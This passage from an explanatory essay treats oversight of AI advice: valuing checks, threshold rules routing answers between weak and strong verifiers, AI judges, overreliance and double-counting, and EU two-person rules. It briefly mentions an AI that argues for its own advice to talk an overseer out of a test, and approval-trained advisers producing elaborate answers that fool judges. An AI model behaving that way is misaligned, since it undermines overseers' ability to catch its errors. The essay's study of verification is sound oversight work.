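Other checks are valuable only in combination. Suppose the update crashes servers that run one particular version of their built-in software, and there are 17 equally likely versions. The manager can ask the vendor which version is affected, or ask a technician which version the hospital has. Either answer alone leaves the chance of a crash at 1 in 17, so a manager who evaluates checks one at a time would buy neither. Together, the answers show whether the update would crash the hospital's servers, which is worth about $59,000.

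The same thing can happen with the telephone calls. After one report of trouble, the chance of a fault is 43%, and she would delay the update. If the next hospital reports no problems, the chance falls to 24%, and after two clean reports it falls to 12%. Both are still above her threshold, so one or two more calls could not change her decision and are worth nothing. A third clean report would lower the chance to 5.4%, below her threshold, so three more calls are worth about $20,800. The rule of stopping when no single check is worthwhile would make her stop calling too early, whereas Wald's test would have her continue.

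Before she stops, she can guard against this by estimating the value of pairs and short sequences of checks. Eight possible checks make only 28 pairs, and in most of them the two checks are obviously unrelated. She can also imagine that every remaining check favours the action she is about to reject. If she would still reject it, she can stop. Otherwise, the combination may be worth evaluating.

### When a fixed budget has to cover many decisions

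Net value is the right measure when the overseer can buy any check that is worth more than it costs. If a fixed budget has to cover many decisions, she should rank checks by value per dollar instead.

The full test has more than five times the net value of a review by the poor version of the second model, which catches 30% of the missed faults. But the $1,000 review returns $8.60 for every dollar spent, while the $15,000 test returns only $3.70.

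If the hospital has $100,000 to spend on 100 updates, it can review all of them and save $860,000. Spending the same amount on six full tests and ten reviews would save about $417,000. Reviews are therefore the better use of a small budget, even though a full test is the better check for any single update. The same reasoning applies when an expert's time is scarce, comparing value per hour instead of value per dollar.

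The ranking also shows whether the budget is too small. Moving one update from the review to the full test costs another $14,000 and saves another $46,500. The manager has a good argument for a larger budget as long as the next dollar spent saves more than a dollar. With a budget of $1.5 million, the hospital could test all 100 updates and save $5.5 million.

If there is money for only a few full tests, they should go to the updates closest to the action threshold, where a test is worth most.

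### Two thresholds for a stream of cases

An organisation that receives thousands of AI answers a day needs a standing rule, because it can't calculate the value of each check by hand. In *When to Trust the Cheap Check*, Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues (2026) study a system with a weak check that scores every answer from 0 to 1 and a strong check whose verdict they treat as the truth. The system accepts answers that score above one threshold, rejects those below another, and sends the rest to the strong check. The MASAI trial similarly used an AI's risk score to decide which mammograms got a second reader.

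They prove that this is the best form of rule when the scores are calibrated. The lowest achievable average cost is

V = E[min{1, λ₁(1 − W)/α₀, λ₂W/α₁}]

where E means the average over all cases, W is the weak check's score, and α₀ and α₁ are the shares of answers that are wrong and right. The unit is the price of one strong check. λ₁ is the penalty for accepting wrong answers, and λ₂ is the penalty for rejecting right ones. For each answer, the system compares the cost of checking, the expected loss from accepting and the expected loss from rejecting, then takes the smallest.

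In the hospital example, the three amounts are c, (1 − W)L and WD. If the full test never made mistakes, the manager should install any update with a score above 98.5%, delay any with a score below 15%, and test those in the testing zone between the two limits.

Calibrated scores aren't necessarily useful. A weak check that gave every update a score of 94% would be perfectly calibrated but would give the manager no new information, so she would have to test everything, at a cost of $15,000 per update. A second weak check might give 99.5% to nine updates in ten and 44.5% to the tenth. The average score is the same, but she now tests only the tenth, and the cost falls to $6,000 per update. Kiyani and colleagues call this quality sharpness, meaning how often the scores are close to 0 or 1. A sharp check is dangerous if it isn't calibrated. If updates that score 99.5% are really sound only 97%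 of the time, installing them untested costs $30,000 each on average, twice the price of the test.

### Adjusting the thresholds as results come in

Real scores are rarely calibrated, and the mix of cases changes. Kiyani and colleagues therefore give an algorithm that adjusts the thresholds as it runs. The operator sets one limit on the share of wrong answers accepted and another on the share of right answers rejected. With a perfect strong check, a 5% limit on wrong answers accepted means the whole system catches at least 95% of wrong answers, and the other limit caps its false-alarm rate.

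The algorithm changes the accept threshold only when the strong check finds a wrong answer. If the answer's score was above the threshold, the system would normally have accepted it, so the threshold goes up. If the score was below, the threshold comes down slightly. With a 5% limit, the upward step is 19 times as large as the downward one, so the threshold settles where one wrong answer in 20 scores above it. Right answers move the reject threshold in the same way.

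They tested it on mathematics problems and small Sudoku puzzles. In Sudoku, the checks applied to each digit the model proposed.

| Rule for Sudoku | Puzzles solved | Strong checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Strong check on every step | 44.2% | 5.32 |
| Two thresholds, 1% error limits | 43.1% | 2.87 |
| Two thresholds, 5% error limits | 42.1% | 2.06 |
| Two thresholds, 20% error limits | 36.2% | 0.76 |
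| Weak check only | 33.6% | 0 |

With 1% limits, the system used 46% fewer strong checks and solved almost as many puzzles. The saving was smaller on the hardest mathematics problems, where the weak scores were less decisive. The system solved 60% of those problems with 2 strong checks per problem, compared with 63.5% and 2.8 checks when it used the strong check every time.

Kiyani and colleagues also prove that the error rates stay near their limits whatever cases arrive, but the guarantee includes a margin that can be large. The margin shrinks as wrong answers accumulate. If the system has seen 1,000 wrong answers and gives the strong check to one in ten of the cases it would otherwise accept, the margin at 95% confidence is still more than 30 percentage points. In their experiments, the error rates settled close to the targets, so the algorithm can do much better than its guarantee. But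 the guarantee itself is too loose for a hospital that sees only a dozen faulty updates a year to rely on.

### Why some accepted cases need a random check

The algorithm also sends a small random share of the high-scoring and low-scoring answers to the strong check. Otherwise, it could not detect the wrong answers it was accepting. For example, if a company's weak check started giving high scores to a new type of fraudulent invoice, then without these random checks the company would pay them all, the threshold would stay where it was, and the records would show no errors.

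Each random check also represents similar cases that went unchecked. If the company checks one accepted invoice in ten at random, the algorithm counts each fraud found this way ten times when it adjusts the threshold. Checking fewer invoices is cheaper but makes the adjustments more erratic.

How many random checks an overseer needs depends on whether mistakes would be discovered without them. A hospital will notice if an update it installed crashes its computers, but a company may never learn that it paid a fraudulent invoice, so the company needs random checks much more. Cases where the advice was rejected need them too, because few organisations find out that advice they refused was right. The selection must be truly random, especially if the adviser could learn which cases people tend to check.

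### Setting a threshold from a hundred labelled cases

An overseer can also choose a threshold once, from past cases. Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) tested this in *JEV-as-a-Judge* with JEV, a cheap AI judge that returns only a verdict and its probabilities. When JEV's confidence was at least 0.9, they accepted its verdict on which of two answers was better. Otherwise they used GPT-6 Astra, which costs about 277 times as much per judgment. On 1,610 new pairs, the combination was right 93.4% of the time, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6 Astra alone, and cost 41% as much.

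A threshold that works on one kind of case can fail on another. With GPT-5.6 Sol as the stronger judge, a threshold of 0.7, chosen using 96 labelled pairs, raised accuracy by 0.8 percentage points on ordinary pairs but lowered it by 4.8 on a harder set, which had supplied only 32 of the 96. Li and colleagues recommend labelling about 100 cases from each kind of work and choosing a threshold that loses no more than two points of accuracy, even on a pessimistic estimate. In a live test on two new sets of hard questions, this rule sent 74% of cases to GPT-6. The combination matched GPT-6's accuracy exactly, but the saving fell to a quarter of the fee.

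The stronger judge in this arrangement is another AI model, so it can't fix errors that both judges make. GPT-6 also made 15 of JEV's 75 errors on the harder set. JEV was more often confident and wrong when the worse answer was more elaborately written. An adviser that learns from human approval may produce such answers, so a confidence threshold is least reliable in cases where an overseer might most need it.

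### Learning which weak check to use

A single weak check may work on easy cases but fail on hard ones. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (Hajihashemi and Shen, 2026) extends the two-threshold rule to several weak checks, each with its own pair of thresholds. For each answer, its algorithm, OMVV, picks one weak check at random, favouring those with the best record so far. The record combines the check's price with how far its scores have been from the strong check's verdicts.

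They tested it with two small Qwen models as the weak checks, priced at 0.1 and 0.2 times a strong check, and set a 20% limit on each kind of error. For comparison, they ran each weak check alone using Kiyani and colleagues' method.

| Dataset | Problems solved: better single check | Problems solved: OMVV | Wrong answers accepted: single checks | Wrong answers accepted: OMVV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
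| MATH | 69.8% | 73.3% | 58% and 77% | 16% |
| Zebra Logic | 75.0% | 85.5% | 56% and 84% | 18% |
| TriviaQA | 80.5% | 83.3% | 33% and 40% | 20% |
| DeepMind Mathematics | 93.8% | 96.7% | 26% and 48% | 14% |

On every dataset, OMVV also cost 2% to 10% less than the cheaper of the two single checks. On the MATH problems, it used the cheaper check 55% of the time for easy problems and 19% of the time for hard ones, without being given difficulty labels.

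These results overstate what learning to choose between checks achieves. OMVV also used evidence that the single checks did not: the share of the model's other answers to the same question that agreed with the one under review. On MATH, the weak checks gave even wrong answers an average score of about 0.83, so this agreement signal may account for much of the improvement. A fairer comparison would have given it to all three.

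Single checks accepted up to 84% of wrong answers under a rule meant to limit the share to 20%. The thresholds evidently had too little time to adjust, given a few hundred problems and such uninformative scores.

### When more checking makes decisions worse

If an overseer uses evidence correctly, a free check can't make her decisions worse on average, because she can always ignore it. Extra checks do harm when a fixed rule forces her to act on them.

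Suppose the hospital delays any update that at least one model flags. Each model costs $1,000, catches 40% of the missed faults and wrongly flags 10% of sound updates, and the models' errors are independent. The total expected cost per update is $46,400 with one model, $41,400 with three and $48,200 with five. With five models, the hospital delays 41% of its sound updates.

If only one of the five models flags an update, the chance of a fault is 4.8%, lower than before any of them checked it. A manager can keep all five models and reduce the cost to $32,900 by delaying only when at least two flag the update.

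Checks that rewrite the answer can also turn a right answer into a wrong one. In *Think Again or Think Longer?*, Dip, Zhou and Zhang (2026) had a small model, Qwen3-4B, solve problems, then test its own answers and change any that failed. On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, its first answers were 93.4% correct. Checking every answer left accuracy at 93.4%, because the model spoiled about as many right answers as it fixed wrong ones. Checking only the 3% of answers picked by a simple classifier raised accuracy to 94.5%.

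The classifier had mostly learned to spot answers that the model had not finished. Only 38 of the 1,319 first attempts ran out of space, and checking raised accuracy on those from 16% to 53%. Checking everything lowered accuracy on the finished answers from 95.7% to 94.6%. The drop was larger on CommonsenseQA, a set of questions about everyday knowledge, where accuracy fell from 76.5% to 72.3%.

On harder mathematics problems, where almost half of the first attempts were unfinished, checking every answer raised accuracy from 59.0% to 75.5%. Checking only about half of them gave 76.3%, a difference that could be due to chance. But letting the model write a longer first attempt reached 76.0% with 28% fewer tokens (the units of text that models process) than selective checking. It also matched selective checking on GSM8K. An overseer should therefore see whether a longer first attempt improves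 the advice before checking it.

All of this comes from one small model checking its own work. *BudgetVerify* tested six larger and smaller models on questions about company accounts. In that study, Jenq and Shen (2026) compared no check, a light check that corrects only obvious slips, and an expensive one that solves the problem again from the documents. They trained a classifier to pick whichever option had the highest value of

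correctness − λ × cost

where correctness is 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one, and λ sets how much accuracy a unit of cost must buy. The classifier could use the question and the first answer but not the result of any check.

Deciding case by case whether to use the expensive check generally came close to the accuracy of always using it, with fewer tokens. For some models it did as well or better, and Jenq and Shen suggest that the expensive check was replacing answers that were already right. They report these results as curves without exact accuracies. Each curve also shows the best of many classifiers, judged on the test questions, so a small advantage over always using the expensive check could be luck. The saving in tokens is better supported, since it appeared with all six models.

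## How overseers ask for the wrong evidence, and what prevents it

An overseer who knows how to value a check can still ask for the wrong evidence. She may stop looking too soon, count the same fact twice, choose a check that would give the same result whether the advice was right or wrong, or not check at all. Each of these mistakes leaves traces in an organisation's records, though often not in the figures it normally monitors.

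### Stopping too soon

The treatment example from Chen and colleagues shows how good advice can lead a doctor to skip a useful test. Before any tests, the patient has a 30% chance of being at low risk, a 60% chance of being unsuited to the treatment and a 10% chance of being severely ill. Treatment is worth 1 to a low-risk patient, -3 to an unsuited one and 3 to a severely ill one. Withholding it is worth 0. The doctor can pay for diagnostic information, which costs more the more uncertainty it removes.

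Without an AI, she investigates before deciding. Suppose an AI that is never wrong tells her whether the patient is severely ill. If so, she treats. If not, the patient has a one-third chance of being at low risk and a two-thirds chance of being unsuited. Treating would then do harm on average, and testing to find out which group the patient belongs to is no longer worthwhile, so she sends the patient home untested.

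| Out of 1,000 patients | Treated without the AI | Treated with the AI |
|---|---|---|
| 100 severely ill | 86 | 100 |
| 300 at low risk | 133 | 0 |
| 600 unsuited | 9 | 0 |
| Average benefit per patient | 0.364 | 0.300 |

With the AI, 14 severely ill patients get treatment they would otherwise have missed and 9 unsuited patients avoid harm, but 133 low-risk patients lose a treatment that would have helped them. The average benefit falls by 17.6%. The patient counts follow from Chen and colleagues' solution.

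By the standard of net value, the doctor has done nothing wrong. She used to spend 0.244 per patient on investigation and now spends nothing, so the benefit minus the cost rises from 0.120 to 0.300. The trouble is that she saves the effort while her patients bear the loss. The same conflict arises wherever employees check AI advice in their own time and customers suffer from the mistakes. (Chen and colleagues also have an example, with a different formula for the cost of information, in which the advice lowers even the net value.)

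A rational overseer is safe from this when there are only two possible states. There is then only one distinction to consider, so advice can change how likely each state looks but can't draw her attention to a different distinction. This protects the hospital's manager, whose update is either sound or faulty, but not the buyer of magnets, who has to consider three possibilities, namely renewal on time, late renewal and refusal.

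With four states, advice can also make a person investigate the wrong thing. Chen and colleagues imagine a person at a triage desk who sorts patients into three serious categories and one routine category. A correct label is worth 30 for a serious case and 5 for a routine one. About 13% of patients fall in each serious category, and the other 62% are routine. Information is hard to get, so without an AI she concentrates on telling the serious categories apart and never labels anyone routine. The AI puts four fifths of the patients in a group where 70% are routine, and for this group she tries to pick out the routine cases instead.

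By their formulas, before she had the AI, she correctly sorted 153 of every 380 serious cases and none of the 620 routine ones. With the AI, she gets 72 serious and 480 routine cases right. Her accuracy rises from 15% to 55%, yet the average value of her decisions falls by less than 1%, from 4.594 to 4.567. Because the drop is so small, the example proves only that such harm is possible. The harm also depends on unequal stakes. Chen and colleagues prove that advice never lowers the quality of this kind of decision when every correct label is worth the same.

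An organisation that watches only its headline figures would count both cases as successes, because the doctor now treats every severely ill patient and the triage desk is more than three times as accurate. The problem shows up as a fall in follow-up tests, record reviews and searches after the AI arrives, so Chen and colleagues recommend logging these investigations alongside the final decisions. The log should separate serious cases from routine ones. To learn whether the skipped investigations mattered, the organisation can carry out a random sample of them anyway.

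### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose that one person in 1,000 has a disease, and that a doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. If the doctor flags a patient, the chance that he has the disease is 6.5%. If the AI flags him too, and its mistakes are unrelated to hers, the chance rises to 83%. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* gives these figures to show the value of an independent second view. But if the AI reads the same X-ray in the same way as the doctor, its agreement adds nothing and the chance stays at 6.5%. A doctor who takes that agreement as independent confirmation could start a dangerous treatment on a patient who is very likely healthy.

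The paper calls this mistake correlation neglect and calculates what it costs. In its model, a person and an AI each estimate an unknown number from clues, some of which they share. The overlap, λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. She treats the AI's estimate as wholly new, so she counts the shared clues twice. Her average squared error is then

1/T + 2λτ_A / T², where T = τ₀ + τ_H + τ_A

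Here τ₀ measures how much anyone would know at the start, τ_H how much her own clues add, and τ_A how much the AI's clues add on their own. If none of the clues overlapped, her error would be 1/T, so the second term is the error that the overlap adds.

The table applies the paper's formulas to a case where τ₀ and τ_H are both 1 and the person already knows two thirds of the AI's clues. Lower numbers are better.

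| Strength of the AI's evidence, compared with hers | She ignores the AI | She counts shared clues twice | She counts shared clues once | The AI decides alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.500 | 0.507 | 0.483 | 0.667 |
| Equal | 0.500 | 0.481 | 0.455 | 0.500 |
| 25% greater | 0.500 | 0.465 | 0.432 | 0.444 |

In the top row, informative advice makes her decisions worse. This can happen only when she already has more than half of the AI's clues. Even then, the advice helps if the AI has enough evidence, which here means at least two thirds as much as she has. Once its evidence is about 11% stronger than hers, she would do better to follow it without adding her own view. But counting the shared clues once beats every other policy in the table, so an overseer who can identify the overlap has no reason to leave out her own view.

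The model explains how the mistake happens but doesn't measure how common it is among real overseers. It assumes that people ignore the overlap completely, which probably overstates the error of anyone who has noticed that the AI read the same file. The paper cites an experiment in which AI predictions worsened radiologists' diagnoses in some circumstances, apparently because of this mistake.

The paper suggests training AI systems to predict what people miss, and designing interfaces that separate new information from old. An overseer can do some of this herself by asking the AI which facts its answer depends on and crossing out those she has already counted. The magnet buyer did this when she traced three trade publications to one press release.

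Records can reveal double counting if they show that an overseer is overconfident when the AI agrees with her. Suppose a manager is about 95% sure in 40 cases where the AI shares her view, but she is right in only 32. She may be overconfident in general. But if her estimates are accurate when she decides alone, she is probably treating the AI's agreement as more evidence than it is.

### Choosing a check that gives the same result either way

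People tend to test an idea by looking for what they would expect to see if it were true. Psychologists call this the positive test strategy, and it often works well. It fails when people would see the same thing if the idea were false. A hospital manager who believes an update is safe might call hospitals with new computers, where she expects it to run smoothly. If the only likely fault affects old computers, those hospitals will report no problems whether or not the update is safe.

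Diagnosticity depends on two probabilities, and people often ask for only one of them. In one experiment, participants try to work out whether a car is model X or model Y. They know that it does more than 25 miles per gallon and has had no major mechanical problems. The experimenter tells them what share of X cars do more than 25 miles per gallon and lets them choose one more figure. The useful choice is the share of Y cars that do. If 70% of X cars do more than 25 miles per gallon, the car's fuel economy points to X if only 30% of Y cars match it, but to Y if 90% of them do. Most participants ask about reliability instead, and end up with two figures they can't compare with anything. Psychologists named this error pseudodiagnosticity in 1979.

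Later work suggests that the tendency depends on how the problem is presented. *On people's understanding of the diagnostic implications of probabilistic data* (Doherty, Chadwick and colleagues, 1996) reports five experiments with 567 university students, and one of its two main conclusions concerns how much structure the task provides. According to *Relevance-driven information search in "pseudodiagnostic" reasoning* (2012), earlier research indicates that people choose better evidence when they must choose between two actions than when they must infer which of two hypotheses is true. An overseer might therefore ask "What would make me delay this update?" instead of "Is this update safe?"

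Experience does little to correct this mistake. In another experiment, university students worked through four problems of this type and learned the right answer after each one. Students who answered correctly almost always chose their data the same way on the next problem, whatever method they had used. Similarly, a manager who asks the wrong hospitals about a sound update will still be right about it, and will probably call the same hospitals next time.

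A related mistake is to want information that can't change the choice. Suppose a patient has an 80% chance of disease A and a 10% chance each of diseases B and C, and that each disease needs its own treatment. A scan is always positive for B, always negative for C, and equally likely to be positive or negative for A. Of 1,000 such patients, 500 will have a positive scan and 500 a negative one, and 400 in each group will have disease A. The scan always rules out one disease, but it is worthless because the doctor should treat for A whatever the result. It is still tempting to order the scan, because not looking seems irresponsible.

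In *Heuristics and biases in diagnostic reasoning*, Baron, Beattie and Hershey (1988) studied this wish for useless information and two related biases, which they called congruence and certainty. Theirs is one of several studies that support asking about both hypotheses at once, which would quickly expose the weakness of the new-computer hospitals. Other experimenters have got people to consider alternatives by showing them both probabilities or having them list the hypotheses themselves.

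An overseer can find a useless check in the records by comparing how often it flagged advice that proved wrong with how often it flagged advice that proved right. If the two rates are about equal, she should stop asking for it. A long run of clean results is weaker evidence that a check is useless than it seems. The hospital's full test should flag about 7.6% of updates, so a working test has a 9% chance of flagging none of 30. If it flagged none of 100, something would almost certainly be wrong with it.

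### Accepting advice without checking it

Overseers often choose no check at all. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) reviewed research on how people respond to mistaken AI answers. They separate three things that studies tend to confuse: whether a person suspects the answer, whether she tries to verify it (and succeeds), and whether she relies on it. All 18 studies they list deal with reliance, but only six deal with verification and two with suspicion. So when a warning doesn't change what people do, we can rarely tell from these studies whether people ignored it or took it seriously but failed to find the mistake.

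A general warning that AI can be wrong is the easiest remedy to apply and the least effective. In a randomised trial with medical students, the warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes had no detectable effect on how far they followed its diagnoses. In another experiment, a message that discredited AI as a source made people more sceptical of AI in general but left them just as susceptible to particular false claims. A general warning doesn't identify which sentences to doubt, so readers would have to check everything to act on it.

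Citing sources helps more. People who saw sources relied less on wrong answers, which Blanchard and colleagues attribute to sources making answers easier to check. The formula for the testing zone supports this explanation. If a check raises almost no false alarms, the lowest error rate that justifies it is nearly proportional to the time it takes. Cutting that time from ten minutes to one therefore makes the check worthwhile for answers that are about ten times less likely to be wrong. Explanations without sources made people rely more on right and wrong answers alike.

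Specific warnings also look promising. In one study covering three kinds of task, people caught more errors when told where the AI tended to fail. For the hospital, such a warning might be that the AI has missed most faults involving old printers. An overseer can write it from her own records, and it takes up no more screen space than a general disclaimer.

Colleagues' behaviour may matter as much as the screen. Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, simulated 400 people who could solve a task alone, accept an AI's answer or verify it. When seeing others accept answers unchecked made doing the same more attractive, verification fell from 29% to 0.2% of choices as this social influence grew stronger.

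Biswas then compared remedies in a simulated group where only 4% of choices still involved checking. Cutting the effort of checking to a quarter raised this to 12%, while making other people's checks visible raised it to 100%. The ranking partly reflects Biswas's assumption that seeing others check influences people more than three times as strongly as seeing others be careless. The simulation also assumes that people copy each other, which an experiment would have to establish, but showing who checked what is still easy enough to try.

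Passi and Singh (2026) point out in *The Oversight Fallacy* that a mostly reliable AI agent can be harder to oversee than an unreliable one, because people grow complacent. They also warn that organisations often make users responsible for an agent's failures without giving them the time or authority to prevent those failures. For example, an employee who has 90 seconds for each case will skip a ten-minute check even if she understands its value.

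Records of final decisions seldom show that people failed to check the advice, because most unchecked advice is right. Logs of people's behaviour are more useful. In one experiment in the review, researchers inserted plausible falsehoods into a language model and recorded 77 people working with it. Those who relied on it too much tended to copy whole paragraphs, skip reading the task at the start and keep returning to the model. Some accepted a falsehood even after hesitating over it. An organisation can look for similar signs, such as approvals within seconds or cited documents that nobody opened. An opened document proves only that someone attempted a check, but planting a few known errors would show whether such checks succeed.

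### Judging the case before seeing the advice

A person who has seen the AI's answer may find it hard to judge the case independently. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), a paper by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience. In the deepfake study, too, people who saw the AI's predictions ended up with less than half of the information those predictions contained.

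One remedy is to make people commit to a judgment, or at least slow down, before they accept the advice. Researchers call such devices cognitive forcing functions. The studies Blanchard and colleagues list include one on nutrition decisions, which Biswas cites as evidence that forcing people to think changes their behaviour. In another, people wrote their own text, or read the source material, before using the AI's text.

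In one experiment, 400 people answered logic questions and estimated quantities from images with AI advice. The researchers tried a permanent disclaimer, highlighting of words with high model uncertainty, and advice that implied an answer without stating it, so that people had to work it out. Each reduced overreliance in at least some versions of the task. But people generally became no better at telling good advice from bad, and some grew more confident after relying on the AI when they shouldn't have. The detection rate and the false-alarm rate rose together, which helps only if wrong advice is common or harmful enough to justify rejecting more of the right advice.

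Judging first also takes time. Suppose a clerk can read and accept the AI's assessment of an insurance claim in one minute, but needs six more to assess the claim herself first. At $60 an hour, those six minutes cost $6. If the AI is wrong on 3% of claims and each mistake costs $500, the average loss is $15 per claim, so judging first has to catch at least 40% of the mistakes to pay for itself, even if it raises no false alarms. If the AI is wrong on only 1% of claims, the average loss is $5, so judging first costs more than it saves even if it catches every mistake.

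For most organisations, it makes sense to have people record their own judgment before seeing the AI's answer only for expensive decisions and a small random sample of the rest. Organisations can also use the sample to measure how accurate people are without the AI and how often they make the same mistakes as the AI, which they can't measure once people have seen its answer.

### Fixed rules and case-by-case decisions

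An organisation can avoid many of these faults by fixing the check in advance. The European Union's AI Act, for example, has a two-person rule for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The European Commission's *Article 14* makes an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum when the requirement is disproportionate under EU or national law.

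The rule does not apply yet. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, the requirements for this class of high-risk systems apply from December 2, 2027. The Act's general date of application was August 2, 2026, but an amending law postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) reports that this law entered into force on July 27, six days before the original deadline.

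Rules like this are quick to apply, whereas the hospital's manager needs half a dozen numbers to value a test. Collecting them for a $50 decision would cost more than any mistake. A rule also makes people easy to hold to account, because an auditor can see whether two people confirmed a match but can't easily tell whether a manager's estimate of 6% was honest.

The best argument for rules is that they withstand pressure. Suppose a director wants an update installed tonight. Without a rule, he only has to persuade the manager that the chance of a fault is 1.5%, and by her own calculation she should skip the test. An AI that argues for its own advice could do the same. The EDPS notes that people may hesitate to override a system because they fear the consequences if it later proves right. If a rule requires the test, the manager doesn't have to defend her decision to run it.

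The main argument against rules is that they cost the same whatever is at stake. Suppose a shop's system proposes 1,000 matches, of which 50 are wrong, and one reviewer catches 40. A second reviewer independently checks all 1,000 for $5 each and catches eight of the remaining ten. The second review costs $5,000, so it is worth paying for only if a wrong match does more than $625 of damage. The damage may be many times that if guards detain an innocent customer, but it is a few dollars at most if a regular customer gets somebody else's discount.

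The calculation assumes that the two reviewers make independent mistakes. If a blurred photograph misleads both, the second might catch only three of the ten, and the break-even damage rises to $1,667. Requiring people to verify a match separately helps because neither can copy the other's answer, but the same photograph can still mislead both. A recital of the Act, reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, justifies the rule by the serious consequences of a wrong match. It allows one of the two people to be the system's operator and says the requirement should not be an unnecessary burden.

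People can also follow a rule without doing the work it was meant to ensure, like the software reviewers who increasingly approved changes without comment. Requiring two signatures may therefore bring no more scrutiny than requiring one. Passi and Singh recommend assigning oversight only to people who have the time, training, authority and expertise to intervene, but a rule requiring these things doesn't provide them.

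A sensible compromise is to do the calculation once and turn the answer into a rule. At a 6% chance of a fault, the hospital's earlier break-even figures mean it should install an update untested if a fault could cost less than about $300,000, test it if the possible loss is between $300,000 and $26 million, and delay it if the loss could be greater. Someone senior can depart from the rule, but only in writing and before any test result is known. The hospital should recalculate the limits when the AI's record changes, because they depend on the 6% figure.

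### A record for each decision

Few organisations could detect any of these faults from their current records. Recording five entries for each decision is enough to detect them. The table shows these entries for the two fictional cases, with invented outcomes and lawyer's fee.

| Entry | Software update | Stock of magnets |
|---|---|---|
| Starting probability that the advice is wrong | 6%, from 12 faults in 200 updates | 40%, after news of the competitor's delay |
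| Action threshold | 9.1% | 12.5% |
| Check chosen and its cost | Full test, $15,000 | Trade lawyer's opinion on the new export rules, $2,000 |
| Result that would change the action | A flag, which would mean delaying | Proof that the rules do not apply, if it brings the chance of a lapse below 12.5% |
| Outcome | No flag; installed; no fault after 30 days | The rules apply; bought the stock; licence renewed six weeks late |

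The overseer should complete the first four entries before she sees the result of the check. If she waits until afterwards, she will easily believe that she would have acted on any result. If she can't fill in the fourth entry, she needn't pay for the check. One more line, noting which facts the AI and the check both rely on, guards against double counting.

If she refused the advice and never learns whether it was right, she should write "unknown" as the outcome. A good outcome also doesn't prove that she chose the right check, as shown by the students who kept repeating successful but uninformative searches. Given a 40% chance that the licence would lapse, the company was right to buy the magnets, and it would still have been right if the ministry had renewed the licence on time. Only a batch of records can show whether her starting probabilities are well calibrated. If they are much too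 high, she has probably been requesting checks she didn't need.
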